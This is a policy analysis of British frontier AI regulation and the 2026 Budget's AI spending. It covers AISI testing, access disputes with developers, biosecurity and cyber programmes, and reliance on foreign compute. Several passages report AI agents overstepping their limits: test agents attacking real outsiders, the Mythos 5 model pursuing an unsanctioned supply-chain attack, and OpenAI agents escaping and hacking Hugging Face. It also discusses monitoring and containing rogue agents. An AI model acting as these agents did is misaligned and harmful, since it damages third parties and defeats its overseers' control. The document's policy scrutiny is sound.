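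With the cyber bill in force, ministers could do more. The August amendments would let them order hospitals and power companies to stop using the model. That would help if the fear was that the model might misbehave inside those organisations' own systems, but it would not affect an outsider who rents the model, which is the fear in this example. The October clause, as Smith described it, would let ministers inspect the company itself and require tests, provided that it counted as a critical supplier. That condition fits the danger poorly, because a developer whose model runs in half the country's power stations would be easier to designate than one whose model is used mainly by criminals.

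Buyers also mentioned an emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic. They could perhaps use them to order British data centres and internet providers to cut off the model.

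In September, some peers called for purpose-made emergency measures, such as a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. A British switch would work on machines in Britain, but ministers would need help from the company or the American government to turn off servers in Texas.

An order to a foreign company is effective only if it can be enforced. If the company has an office in London and a large British business, a court can reach its assets, and the company has British revenue to protect. If it only sells access over the internet, it might ignore a fine. Blocking its service in the UK would then be the main sanction left, but a determined attacker can get round a block by routing traffic through another country.

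If the company in the example had published the model's weights, ministers could do much less, because nobody can recall the copies. They could still stop essential services from running the model, and perhaps have copies removed from British data centres. Smith noted that the October clause might cover a developer if an essential service had built on its open-weight model. Inspectors might then learn something from the company about how to defend against the model, and might persuade it to keep its next set of weights private. But the hospital's protection would depend on how well it had secured its own network. Legal power over an open model is therefore most useful before release, though ministers have the least power at that stage.

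### The case for a frontier AI law and the case against

The best reason for a law is that fining a company after the event, though reasonable for a data leak, is a poor way to deal with a harm that spreads in hours or can't be undone. Requiring companies to report incidents, and to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, would let the state act earlier. It would also give legal backing to testing that now depends on the goodwill of the companies and Washington. Narayan's October statement described weeks of work with the companies and Washington to retain AISI's access.

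The other gap that supporters want to close is responsibility for what AI agents do. James Arnott, a partner at Pinsent Masons, told Breese that AI agents apparently cannot be liable for fraud in the UK. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, argued that the companies that develop and deploy the agents must be responsible, since nobody else could have changed the outcome. Narayan said in February that people who suffer loss can sue for breach of contract or for negligence and similar wrongs. That may work for a single customer's loss, but when Lord Murray asked whether the courts and regulators had the capacity to handle harm on a massive scale, Narayan admitted that this was a continuing concern.

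Reynolds responds that a law could cause Britain to lose access to the best models. Officials also fear that AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Without that access, ministers would know much less about when to use their new authority over the companies.

The evidence for such a loss is weaker than the warning suggests. Smith argued that regulatory friction already slows access, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The EU regulates the development of frontier AI and Britain does not, yet the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and other rules may account for some of that difference.

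The figures give little support to the idea that companies would cut Britain off over a modest law. Part of Reynolds's case still stands, because the percentages count minor updates and major new models equally, and a delay of a few weeks to the best cyber defence tool could be serious. The figures also cover how companies reacted to European rules, whereas Reynolds is worried about how the American government might react to British ones.

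Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. But California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Reynolds could fairly answer that the US government can't easily deny New Yorkers an American product, whereas it has already delayed British access to some models.

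Britain does have some AI developers to regulate. Narayan told the human rights committee that many of the people who work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, are at Google DeepMind in King's Cross. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the company made it. Britain does this with imported cars. But a company with the best AI model is in a stronger position than most carmakers to reject the terms and stop selling in Britain, because its customers have no equally good alternative.

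A law copied from the American states would put access at the least risk. The leading companies have to meet similar requirements at home, so complying with a British regulator would take little extra work and give them little excuse to leave. Ministers would at least learn when something had gone wrong, which is what Onwurah asked for in her letter about the OpenAI incident. They would need a stronger law to stop a release, and the stronger the law, the more seriously they would have to take Reynolds's warning.

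Those who want a British law disagree about how much it should do. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. This is partly an answer to the complaint Narayan made in February that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes quickly. The regulator could revise how it applied a principle without going back to Parliament, but companies would be less certain what the rules required.

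The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* takes a more cautious position, arguing that if ministers begin with a narrow bill, the aim should be to build up regulators' capacity and improve the science of testing frontier models for risks to public safety. Such a bill would not restrain anyone at first, but it would put ministers in a better position to decide later whether to impose restraints.

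Smith's objection to the cyber clause also supports the case for a separate bill, though she doesn't argue for one. She complained that the government had introduced sweeping powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine them. A frontier AI bill would go through every stage in both Houses, so MPs could debate which models it covered, who could order a test and how a company might appeal.

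The United States has chosen voluntary commitments for now. Leading companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026, and six of them have agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported. The accord carries none of the risk to British access that worries Reynolds, and it may improve safety inside companies that Britain cannot compel. But British ministers cannot enforce it if a company abandons its commitments.

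## What the Budget gave to AI, and how the totals are reached

Ministers had no frontier AI bill to offer in October, but they did announce funding for AI. The items with stated amounts total £685 million. About 70% of that is for security, and the rest is for British companies, research, skills and local projects.

The government announced most of the items on 24 October without giving a combined figure, and press totals range from about £600 million to more than £700 million. In the table, a dash means that no period was reported for the money.

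| Item | Amount | Period | Announced | New or existing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative: £100m for a laboratory, £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165m | – | 24 October | New initiative |
| AISI | £120m | – | 24 October | Extra money for an existing body |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70m | – | 24 October | New centre |
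| National Cyber Shield, to improve cyber defences with AI agents | £60m | – | 24 October | Plan public by July |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60m | – | 24 October | Extra money for a fund launched in April |
| Research and procurement | £60m | – | 24 October | Unclear |
| Local partnerships | £30m | – | 24 October | Unclear |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years | 24 October | Extra money for a body being set up |
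| Chip design academy | £18m | – | 24 October | Unclear |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | – | 24 October | Unclear |
| **Subtotal** | **£621m** | | | |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to deal with AI agents that escape control | £40m | – | 28 October | New unit |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and other public services | £24m | – | 28 October | Unclear |
| **Total** | **£685m** | | | |

### Why the published totals differ

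EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the October items to get the subtotal of £621 million. Without the £15 million prize, which is easy to miss, they come to £606 million. Both sums fit the "more than £600 million" that City AM reported that weekend.

Dunya News rounded the package to £600 million and called all of it security funding in its headline, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The headline overstates the security funding, since a third of the October money was for other purposes. Some of the security money also supports industry, though, because the National Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies.

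Healey had announced about nine-tenths of the £685 million before he gave the Budget. The only new items with a stated amount were the agentic unit and the money for public services, which together cost £64 million. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total at more than £700 million, at least £15 million above the sum in the table. It is unclear what makes up the difference, but it may include an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester, which EconoTimes mentioned without giving an amount.

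Another is the money for research on jobs, which the government described in two ways. HM Treasury promised "£10 million per year" to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The AI Economics Institute, which will study AI's effects on the economy, is to get £23 million over three years, or a little under £8 million a year. EconoTimes listed the two separately but left the £10 million a year out of its sum. If they are separate, and the annual money also lasts three years, the total rises to £715 million and the gap disappears.

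The £23 million and the £10 million a year more likely overlap. 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting, described the £23 million as an addition for an institute the government was already setting up. If ministers had previously set aside about £7 million for it, the institute would have £30 million in all, or £10 million a year for three years. This is only a guess from the arithmetic. If it is right, adding the £10 million a year to the table counts most of the money twice, and the true total is still below £700 million.

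The missing spending periods matter more than the missing £15 million. If all the money were spread over three years, like the institute's, the package would average about £228 million a year, compared with £137 million over five years. A government can make a programme look larger by announcing several years of spending as one sum. Nobody can properly compare these items with last year's spending until their periods are known.

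Even the higher average is small by Budget standards. Healey also simplified the paperwork for research tax credits, which let companies claim back part of what they spend on research. Because more companies will claim, the change will cost an estimated £70 million a year by 2030–31, as much as the new vulnerability centre is to get in total.

### New money and existing budgets

Several items add to existing programmes. The Sovereign AI Fund began with £500 million, so the extra £60 million increases it by 12%. AISI's £120 million is also on top of earlier funding. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, had written about the National Cyber Shield by July, but that doesn't show whether ministers had already set aside its £60 million.

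Money can be new to the body that receives it without adding to total government spending, because ministers may take it from another programme. One example in the Budget, outside the AI package, is the £1 billion that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, is to concentrate on "big bets" in priority clusters around the country. Coe (2026) explains in *The Budget*, written for the research news service Research Agenda, that the funder will redirect this from money it already has.

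It is uncertain how much of the £685 million came from existing budgets in this way. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes all the policy in the Budget as "fully funded over the forecast". That claim covers the public finances as a whole, so a department could still have to drop one project to pay for another.

Departments will have to make savings in any case. Burnham inherited a Defence Investment Plan, published in June, that relied partly on a 1% cut to every department's capital budget over four years. The Budget cuts capital spending by a further 1% from 2027–28 to 2029–30, which is meant to raise £3 billion. Capital budgets usually pay for buildings and equipment, but the national accounts also count research and development as capital spending. Coe estimates that the business and science department will lose around £1 billion from its four-year capital allocation of £62 billion.

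That is more than the whole AI package. The comparison is rough because the cut applies to the department's entire capital budget, and some of the AI money goes to bodies outside the department, such as AISI. But it shows that the government can spend more on AI while spending less on science.

Alicia Greated, who runs the Campaign for Science and Engineering, raised this danger in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK budget 2026* (2026). She feared that departments looking for savings would find research "more expendable" than infrastructure, though she was glad the Budget made no major change to the structure of research funding. Andrew Morris, president of the Academy of Medical Sciences, was more positive, saying the Budget backed research and rightly recognised what AI could do for National Health Service productivity. But he too wanted ministers to maintain research funding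 in next year's Spending Review, which he expected to be tight.

Both speak for people who depend on research funding, and the Science Media Centre cautions that everyone it quotes could seem to have a stake. Greated's worry is still reasonable, because a minister who has just announced an AI laboratory would be embarrassed to cancel it, while few voters would notice if a department awarded fewer chemistry grants. The named AI programmes are therefore probably safer than the wider research from which they will recruit.

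The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic forecasts, provided the closest thing to an independent check on the costs. It examined the costings of several tax and spending measures announced since March, and often asked departments for more information or changes. The Treasury sent it an early version of the Budget package on 25 September, a month before the public heard about the AI money. Such scrutiny can identify measures that will cost more than ministers admit, but it doesn't test whether an AI laboratory is a good way to prevent an epidemic.

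### The £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic

The table leaves out the largest figure in the October announcement, the two companies' support for the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds this support to the government's £100 million for a total of up to £300 million, so the companies would provide up to two-thirds of the backing.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies' contributions are not in cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will give up to £100 million, including model credits, access to models and technical support.

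The lab can spend the credits only with the company that issued them, at that company's prices, so it can't use them to pay a biologist or buy laboratory equipment. The company's real cost is the computing it uses to answer the lab's requests, which may be well below the face value of the credits, and unused credits cost it almost nothing.

The offer may still be worth a lot. The lab intends to use frontier models heavily and would otherwise have to pay for them out of its £100 million. It will also get what both companies call trusted access, which generally lets vetted users do sensitive work that a model's safeguards would block for the public. A biosecurity researcher may need that access more than a discount. But including the credits in the table at face value would raise the total to £885 million without giving ministers any more money to spend.

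### Healey's case for the state

In *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) said the Budget aimed to give people and businesses some relief from rising costs, back enterprise, and tackle big challenges such as energy and national security. AI could fit under either of the last two aims. According to Koopman, Healey told MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in ..." and promised an approach built on security and sovereignty.

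His argument is strong for much of the security spending. Everyone benefits when somebody detects an epidemic early, but it is hard to charge them for it, so private companies will do too little monitoring. Independent testing of AI models has a similar problem, since a developer has an interest in the result of its own tests. The argument is weaker for buying shares in AI companies, which private investors already do. The government has to show that it will back firms those investors would miss, or obtain something for the country that the investors would not ask for.

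The Treasury argued that the country will gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. Citing OECD estimates, it said AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Britain's productivity grew by just over 2% last year, so even the low figure would be noticeable. Compounded over ten years, the range implies productivity 4% to 14% higher than it would otherwise have been.

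The OECD gave the same range for countries such as Britain and the United States in a 2025 working paper on the G7 economies. Its economists combined studies of how much AI helps people do particular tasks with estimates of how much of each economy's work AI could assist and how quickly firms would adopt it. The low end of the range assumes slow adoption, and the high end assumes that more firms use AI and that it can help with more of their work. Britain's estimated gain is relatively high because so much of its economy is finance and other office-based services. The task studies used much weaker models than those on sale by the time of the Budget.

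The range describes what might happen if British firms use AI, whoever makes it. A London law firm that works faster with an American model adds to British productivity just as it would with a British one. The estimate supports helping businesses to adopt AI but gives little reason to prefer home-grown technology, so Healey's case for sovereignty has to depend on security and on who keeps the profits. The range is also not a forecast of what the £685 million will achieve, since firms would adopt a good deal of AI without that money.

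Businesses may need something other than money. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of Valliance, welcomed the Budget's focus on safety but told Koopman that firms needed clearer guidance. Ministers promised to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source. A consultation costs little and binds nobody, but if it led to a law that made technology companies pay for the damage their insecure products cause, that law would do more to stop them from letting rip than any of the programmes in the table.

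## Public bodies meant to find and contain AI risks

Most of the security money in the Budget will go to public bodies that look for dangers in AI or try to limit the harm it does. Each of these bodies relies on an AI company, a hospital or a minister to act on its work.

### How AISI tests a model

The AI Security Institute usually starts work on a new frontier model when the developer gives it access, ideally before public release. It has to choose which models to test, and in 2024 it said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time, because it would learn most from these about where the technology was heading. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the main subjects of the institute's tests as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence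 on people.

Many of the AI Security Institute's tests use tasks of increasing difficulty. For cyber security, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts tasks into four levels, from those suited to a technical non-expert to those that need an expert, and plots the share that each model completes. In biology and chemistry, testers ask models to write laboratory protocols and compare the results with the work of people with PhDs. The autonomy tests include simplified versions of two abilities that could make a model hard to control: copying itself and doing AI research. The results came from more than 30 models that the institute had evaluated since November 2023, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK.

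A high score is good evidence that a model can do a task, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because another team with more time or better tools might get the same model to do it. This is a weakness when a company wants to release a model within days. But government testers can use national security information to judge how much an ability would help an attacker, which gives them an advantage over the company's own staff.

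AISI reports what it finds to the developer and to the government. This seems to work well for flaws the developer can repair. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Developers have strong reason to fix such flaws, since hostile users may otherwise find them.

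A finding that the whole model is too dangerous to sell would cost the company much more. *Guardrails for growth*, which MPs on Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public testers and the company disagree about safety. Ministers cannot order a delay, so the company would decide whether to sell the model.

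### When companies withhold a model

The companies may also refuse to let AISI test a model at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that both companies were likely to keep new models from AISI, and that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit one. In February, Narayan had described AISI's access as unmatched.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House had asked the frontier labs to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. News of the restored access came out on 11 October, the day before Narayan's speech at Imperial College.

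If a company releases a model during the 17-day gap, AISI can still test it afterwards, much as any customer could, but can no longer get flaws fixed before criminals can use them. Even without a release, ministers would know less about what was coming.

Byrne's committee listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain models as one of ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. Such a power would help if a company were merely reluctant or wanted to save time, but it would help less if the American government had asked the company to refuse. The company would then have to disappoint one of the two governments, and its headquarters, most of its staff and probably its largest customers are in the United States.

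### AISI's staff and funding

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard the staff as its most important asset, and note that it has attracted them despite paying less than private companies.

Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, pledged £240 million for the institute in the June 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for several years, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review*. At £66 million a year, that would last a little over three and a half years. The Prime Minister's Office gave a lower figure this November, saying that the Budget's security money came on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The two figures may cover different periods, since three years at £66 million comes to £198 million.

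The extra £120 million from the Budget equals nearly two years of the institute's spending at the present rate. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%. HM Treasury wants the institute to use the money to test new systems, research their risks and develop technical standards. The institute can buy computing time and pay more researchers, but the funding doesn't give it the right to see unreleased models.

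### What the tests found in 2026

Besides measuring how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) studied safeguards for open-weight models this year. In October, it published an assessment of AI models that work with proteins. Developers of these models can filter the training data to remove material that would give the model hazardous knowledge. The testers found this method effective and selective, so it need not ruin the model for legitimate science. But fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data, may undo the effect of filtering. A developer who publishes such a model should therefore treat filtering as one layer of protection among several.

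This is consistent with the letter the institute's directors sent to Burnham in November. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their assigned task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against targets outside the test.

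The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and the environments they run in. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute published an inquiry into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on). The institute deserves credit for disclosing its own failure. The incident also shows how hard realistic testing has become. Testers may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal if they cut it off from the internet, but connecting it may cause the harm they are trying to measure.

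### The technical standards of 12 October

The August incident happened during a test, as did the July escape of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Neither involved a customer misusing a finished product. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which the AI Security Institute published a few hours after Narayan's speech, argues that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems.

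The document sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent, and how it plans to work on them with developers and other public bodies such as its American counterpart. This carries out a promise Burnham made at the United Nations in September to work towards standards under which companies develop the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

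Monitoring is one subject that needs better practice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) returned to it on 2 December in its *Technical primer* (2026), which defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For example, a company might have software read every command an agent issues and alert a person when one looks wrong. Many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers know little about their limits. Some of the most useful could also become less effective as AI develops, as AISI had warned in May.

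The focus on development is sensible because a test shortly before release cannot protect the public from an agent that escapes a laboratory months earlier. Ministers would also learn little from such a test about models that a company uses only internally. Byrne's committee identified a similar gap when it called controls on training, internal use and containment insufficient.

But the institute says in the document that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes the practices will later inform formal technical standards. A standard can become binding in practice without a new regulator, for instance if government departments refuse to buy from companies that ignore it, or if courts treat it as a measure of reasonable care. Until then, developers can skip any practice they find too slow or expensive.

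The companies will also help to write the practices. They know which controls work inside their own systems, and rules drafted without them might be useless, but they have an interest in keeping the rules light. AISI is better placed than most civil servants to tell a real technical difficulty from an excuse, which is a good reason to give it more researchers.

### The vulnerability centre and the National Cyber Shield

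The Budget's cyber programmes protect the systems that AI might attack, so they need less from the developers. The problem they address is growing quickly. Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and the NCSC has said Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

Ministers had settled the purposes and funding of the new programmes by the Budget, but left much of the detail for later.

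| Body | Money | What ministers specified | What the announcements left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | It will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Who will run it, and whether owners must let it in or repair what it finds |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | It will use AI agents to improve cyber defences, and includes a £25m challenge fund | How it will spend the other £35m, and the rules of the regulatory sandbox |
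| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | It will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls | Where it will get its information, and whether it can order anyone to act |

The NERV Centre uses information about computer systems, such as which machines a water company has connected to the internet and what software they run. AI tools can search this information for known weaknesses and possibly find new ones. This is useful if the right person gets a warning with enough detail to fix the problem before an attacker finds it.

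Byrne's committee pointed out that using AI to discover vulnerabilities protects key services only if somebody can identify the affected systems and deploy a fix. That depends on the systems' owners. If the centre finds a flaw in the software of a hospital scanner, for example, the hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to write a repair, then take the scanner out of use to install it. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting that model, there may be no repair. The hospital could disconnect the scanner from the network, but doctors might then wait longer for the images.

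If the centre found flaws faster than hospitals could fix them, it would mainly add to the list of unfixed flaws. That list would be valuable to an attacker, so the centre would have to protect it unusually well. The Budget's separate £24 million for cyber security in public services could pay for some of the repairs, but it is only about a third of what the centre will get.

The National Cyber Shield uses AI agents for cyber defence. An agent can monitor a network all night, investigate an unusual login and, if its owner allows it, disconnect an infected computer within seconds. The main reason to use agents is their speed, because an attacker using AI may do serious damage before a human analyst has read the first alert.

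The challenge fund will support British AI and cyber security firms. Such funds usually set a problem and pay companies to solve it, which suits small firms that struggle to win ordinary government contracts. But a firm may build an impressive prototype that no hospital or power company buys.

The sandbox is meant to help with that by supporting the use of defensive agents in critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with clearer or looser rules than usual. Without the sandbox, a power company might avoid a defensive agent for fear of breaking safety rules if the agent shut down the wrong machine. In October, ministers had promised only to work out what the sandbox should cover.

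They will need to be careful about how much freedom the agents get. An agent that can disconnect computers across a hospital needs extensive access, which becomes dangerous if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that the NCSC had advised organisations to keep agents in sandboxes, supervise them and restrict what they can reach. (A sandbox here is a sealed-off part of a computer system and has nothing to do with regulators.) However, a tightly restricted agent that has to wait for human approval loses some of the speed that is the reason for using it. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents take steps that people can easily reverse and require approval for the rest.

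The National Cyber Action Plan, which the Prime Minister's Office promised for 9 December, may settle some of the open questions in the table.

### The National Agentic Security Unit

So the government is about to spread AI agents through public services while setting up a unit for agents that go wrong. Koopman reported that the unit will develop ways to monitor rogue agents and respond to incidents, so it is only starting to build those abilities. Two weeks before the Budget, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described wider government plans that included new incident response and changes to the law.

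The unit would find the best evidence of a rogue agent in the records of the company whose servers run the model and those of the business that gave the agent its task. A victim sees only the last part of the agent's activity, perhaps a login from an unfamiliar address, and may not be able to tell an AI agent from a human hacker.

The company or the business could tell the unit when it loses control of an agent, but no general duty requires a developer to report such an incident, and a company might prefer to deal with an embarrassing one quietly. Byrne's committee listed the lack of compulsory reporting among the ten gaps it identified. The near-miss reporting that ministers were considering for the cyber bill would help the unit more than a larger budget would.

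AISI's experience in August suggests how difficult the job will be. Its staff had designed the test, knew which agents were running and controlled their internet connection, yet the agents still acted against outsiders. The unit will often have none of these advantages. It might be looking for a small business's agent that was bought from one company, runs on a second company's servers and uses a third company's model.

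An agent is easier to stop if it uses a closed model, because the developer can cut off the account, probably within minutes of agreeing that something is wrong. The unit then mainly needs a phone number for the developer that is answered at any hour. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a machine abroad, the unit would have to find the machine and persuade its owner or a foreign police force to act, while British organisations block its traffic as best they can.

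The unit could still be useful without new powers. Today a hospital attacked by an agent might call the police, the NCSC, AISI or the company that made the model. A single team with good contacts at all of them could save hours. Ministers will have to decide how the unit divides its work with AISI and the NCSC. If all three investigate the same agent separately, the hospital will be little better off.

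### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Koopman (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*, describes the biosecurity initiative as the largest single project in the package, with £100 million going to the Lab. Ministers worry that natural outbreaks will continue and that AI could make it easier for someone to cause one deliberately. Byrne's committee noted that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

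The Lab will be an independent, non-profit organisation. The Cabinet Office wants it to recruit technical staff much as AISI does and to have enough autonomy to move as fast as a company. It will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster.

Surveillance generally means looking for unusual patterns in information that health and veterinary services collect. For example, similar clusters of odd test results in three towns might be an early sign of an outbreak, though a cluster in only one town may mean nothing. AI can search far more of this information than people can. The Lab would pass a warning to the agencies that deal with outbreaks, such as the UK Health Security Agency for people and the Animal and Plant Health Agency for livestock and crops. The initiative also includes the Defence Science and Technology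 Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces.

A better model will not help the Lab much if hospitals send information late or in formats that computers can't combine. And if the Lab raises too many false alarms, the agencies may start to ignore it. AI may shorten the Lab's search for a promising vaccine design, but somebody still has to test the vaccine on people, manufacture it and give it to the public. The Lab plans to work with the medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, which could save time at one of those stages.

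Four companies will support the Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide credits and model access. Google DeepMind will offer its scientists and biosecurity experts for joint research, and "will look to provide" access to its Gemini models and specialised science models. Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences, will provide its biology models and technical expertise.

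Google DeepMind's wording is more cautious than the others', and the government put no cash value on DeepMind's contribution or Basecamp's. Ministers also hope to attract philanthropic money.

The Cabinet Office promised a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities, with details to follow. Its membership will matter because the Lab's remit includes biological risks that AI creates. A researcher at the Lab might discover that a model from one of the four companies gives an amateur dangerous help. The Lab would need a rule, agreed in advance, about whom to tell and how soon, and the company should have no say in whether AISI and ministers hear about it.

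Work that AISI published two days after the announcement may also be useful to the Lab. AISI tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this easily, requiring people to apply for access to a dangerous tool protects the public less than it appears to, and the trusted access that companies are offering the Lab would be less exclusive.

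### Relying on the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that Narayan says must not "let rip" with AI. They also supply the models that AISI tests and up to two-thirds of the Lab's initial backing. Many of the people with the expertise to check these models gained it at the same few firms. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director there, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

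The objection is that a government in this position will hesitate to upset its suppliers. A minister considering a tough law has to think about whether a company would respond by sending its next model to AISI a week late, or by being less generous when the Lab's credits run out. This could influence the decision even if nobody made a threat.

Supporters of working with the companies reply that testing and defence would be impossible without them. AISI needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model that exists only on the company's servers. Defenders also need models at least as good as the attackers', and these firms own the best ones. A biosecurity lab that refused American help on principle might end up with weaker tools than the people it was guarding against. A government that hired nobody with experience at a frontier lab would also be easier for the labs to mislead.

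This is a persuasive case for cooperation in general, but not for every form of it. A food inspector also needs to get into the factory, but has a legal right to enter that the owner cannot withdraw. AISI will need the companies' technical help under any law, but it depends on their goodwill because Parliament has not given it a right of access. A law would not remove the problem of Washington, but it would at least make refusal harder for a company that wants to do business in Britain.

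The credits are harder to defend as a necessity, because the government could have bought the same services with public money, choosing the supplier for each project and switching when a better model came along. But it would then have had to find up to £200 million more or run a smaller Lab, so accepting the offer was probably reasonable. Having several companies involved also protects the Lab, because if one left, the Lab's researchers could move some of their work to another company's models. The Lab would be at greater risk if it built its main systems around one company's model and the free credits then ran out.

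There is some evidence so far that AISI has kept its independence. It published its inquiry into the behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 23 October, the day before the government announced Anthropic's support for the Lab. A month later, its directors told the prime minister that the industry's safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. Neither publication helped the companies' image. But publishing an unwelcome finding is easier than trying to stop a profitable release, which AISI has had no legal power to do.

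The institute can also do more work that doesn't need anyone's permission. It can test open-weight models as soon as they are released, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other countries' safety institutes already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British firms become trusted testers of AI, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet its requirements. They also suggest research into ways to verify developers' claims about their systems and to trace what an agent has done and for whom.

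These proposals would make AISI less vulnerable to another 17-day gap. They would not remove the conflict of interest, because a commercial tester is often paid by the company whose product it checks and may lose the next contract if it is too strict. Taxpayers, by contrast, fund AISI. For the most dangerous abilities, where a lenient test could lead to deaths, the government would do better to keep testing within public bodies and use private firms for the rest.

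## How far Britain depends on foreign AI

Liz Kendall said in April 2026, when she was technology secretary, that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier. Her speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), did not name the companies or her source. The number almost certainly comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. It estimated that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Its figure for early 2024 was 63%, or about 60% in an earlier edition, so the rise that Kendall described took nearly two years rather than one.

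The American share must be higher than 71%, because American companies outside the five, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave, also own chips. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. These are estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, and they don't show how much Britain relies on any of the owners. Britain's reliance varies a good deal between the chips, the data centres that house them, the models that run on them and the products that people use.

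### The foreign share of each layer

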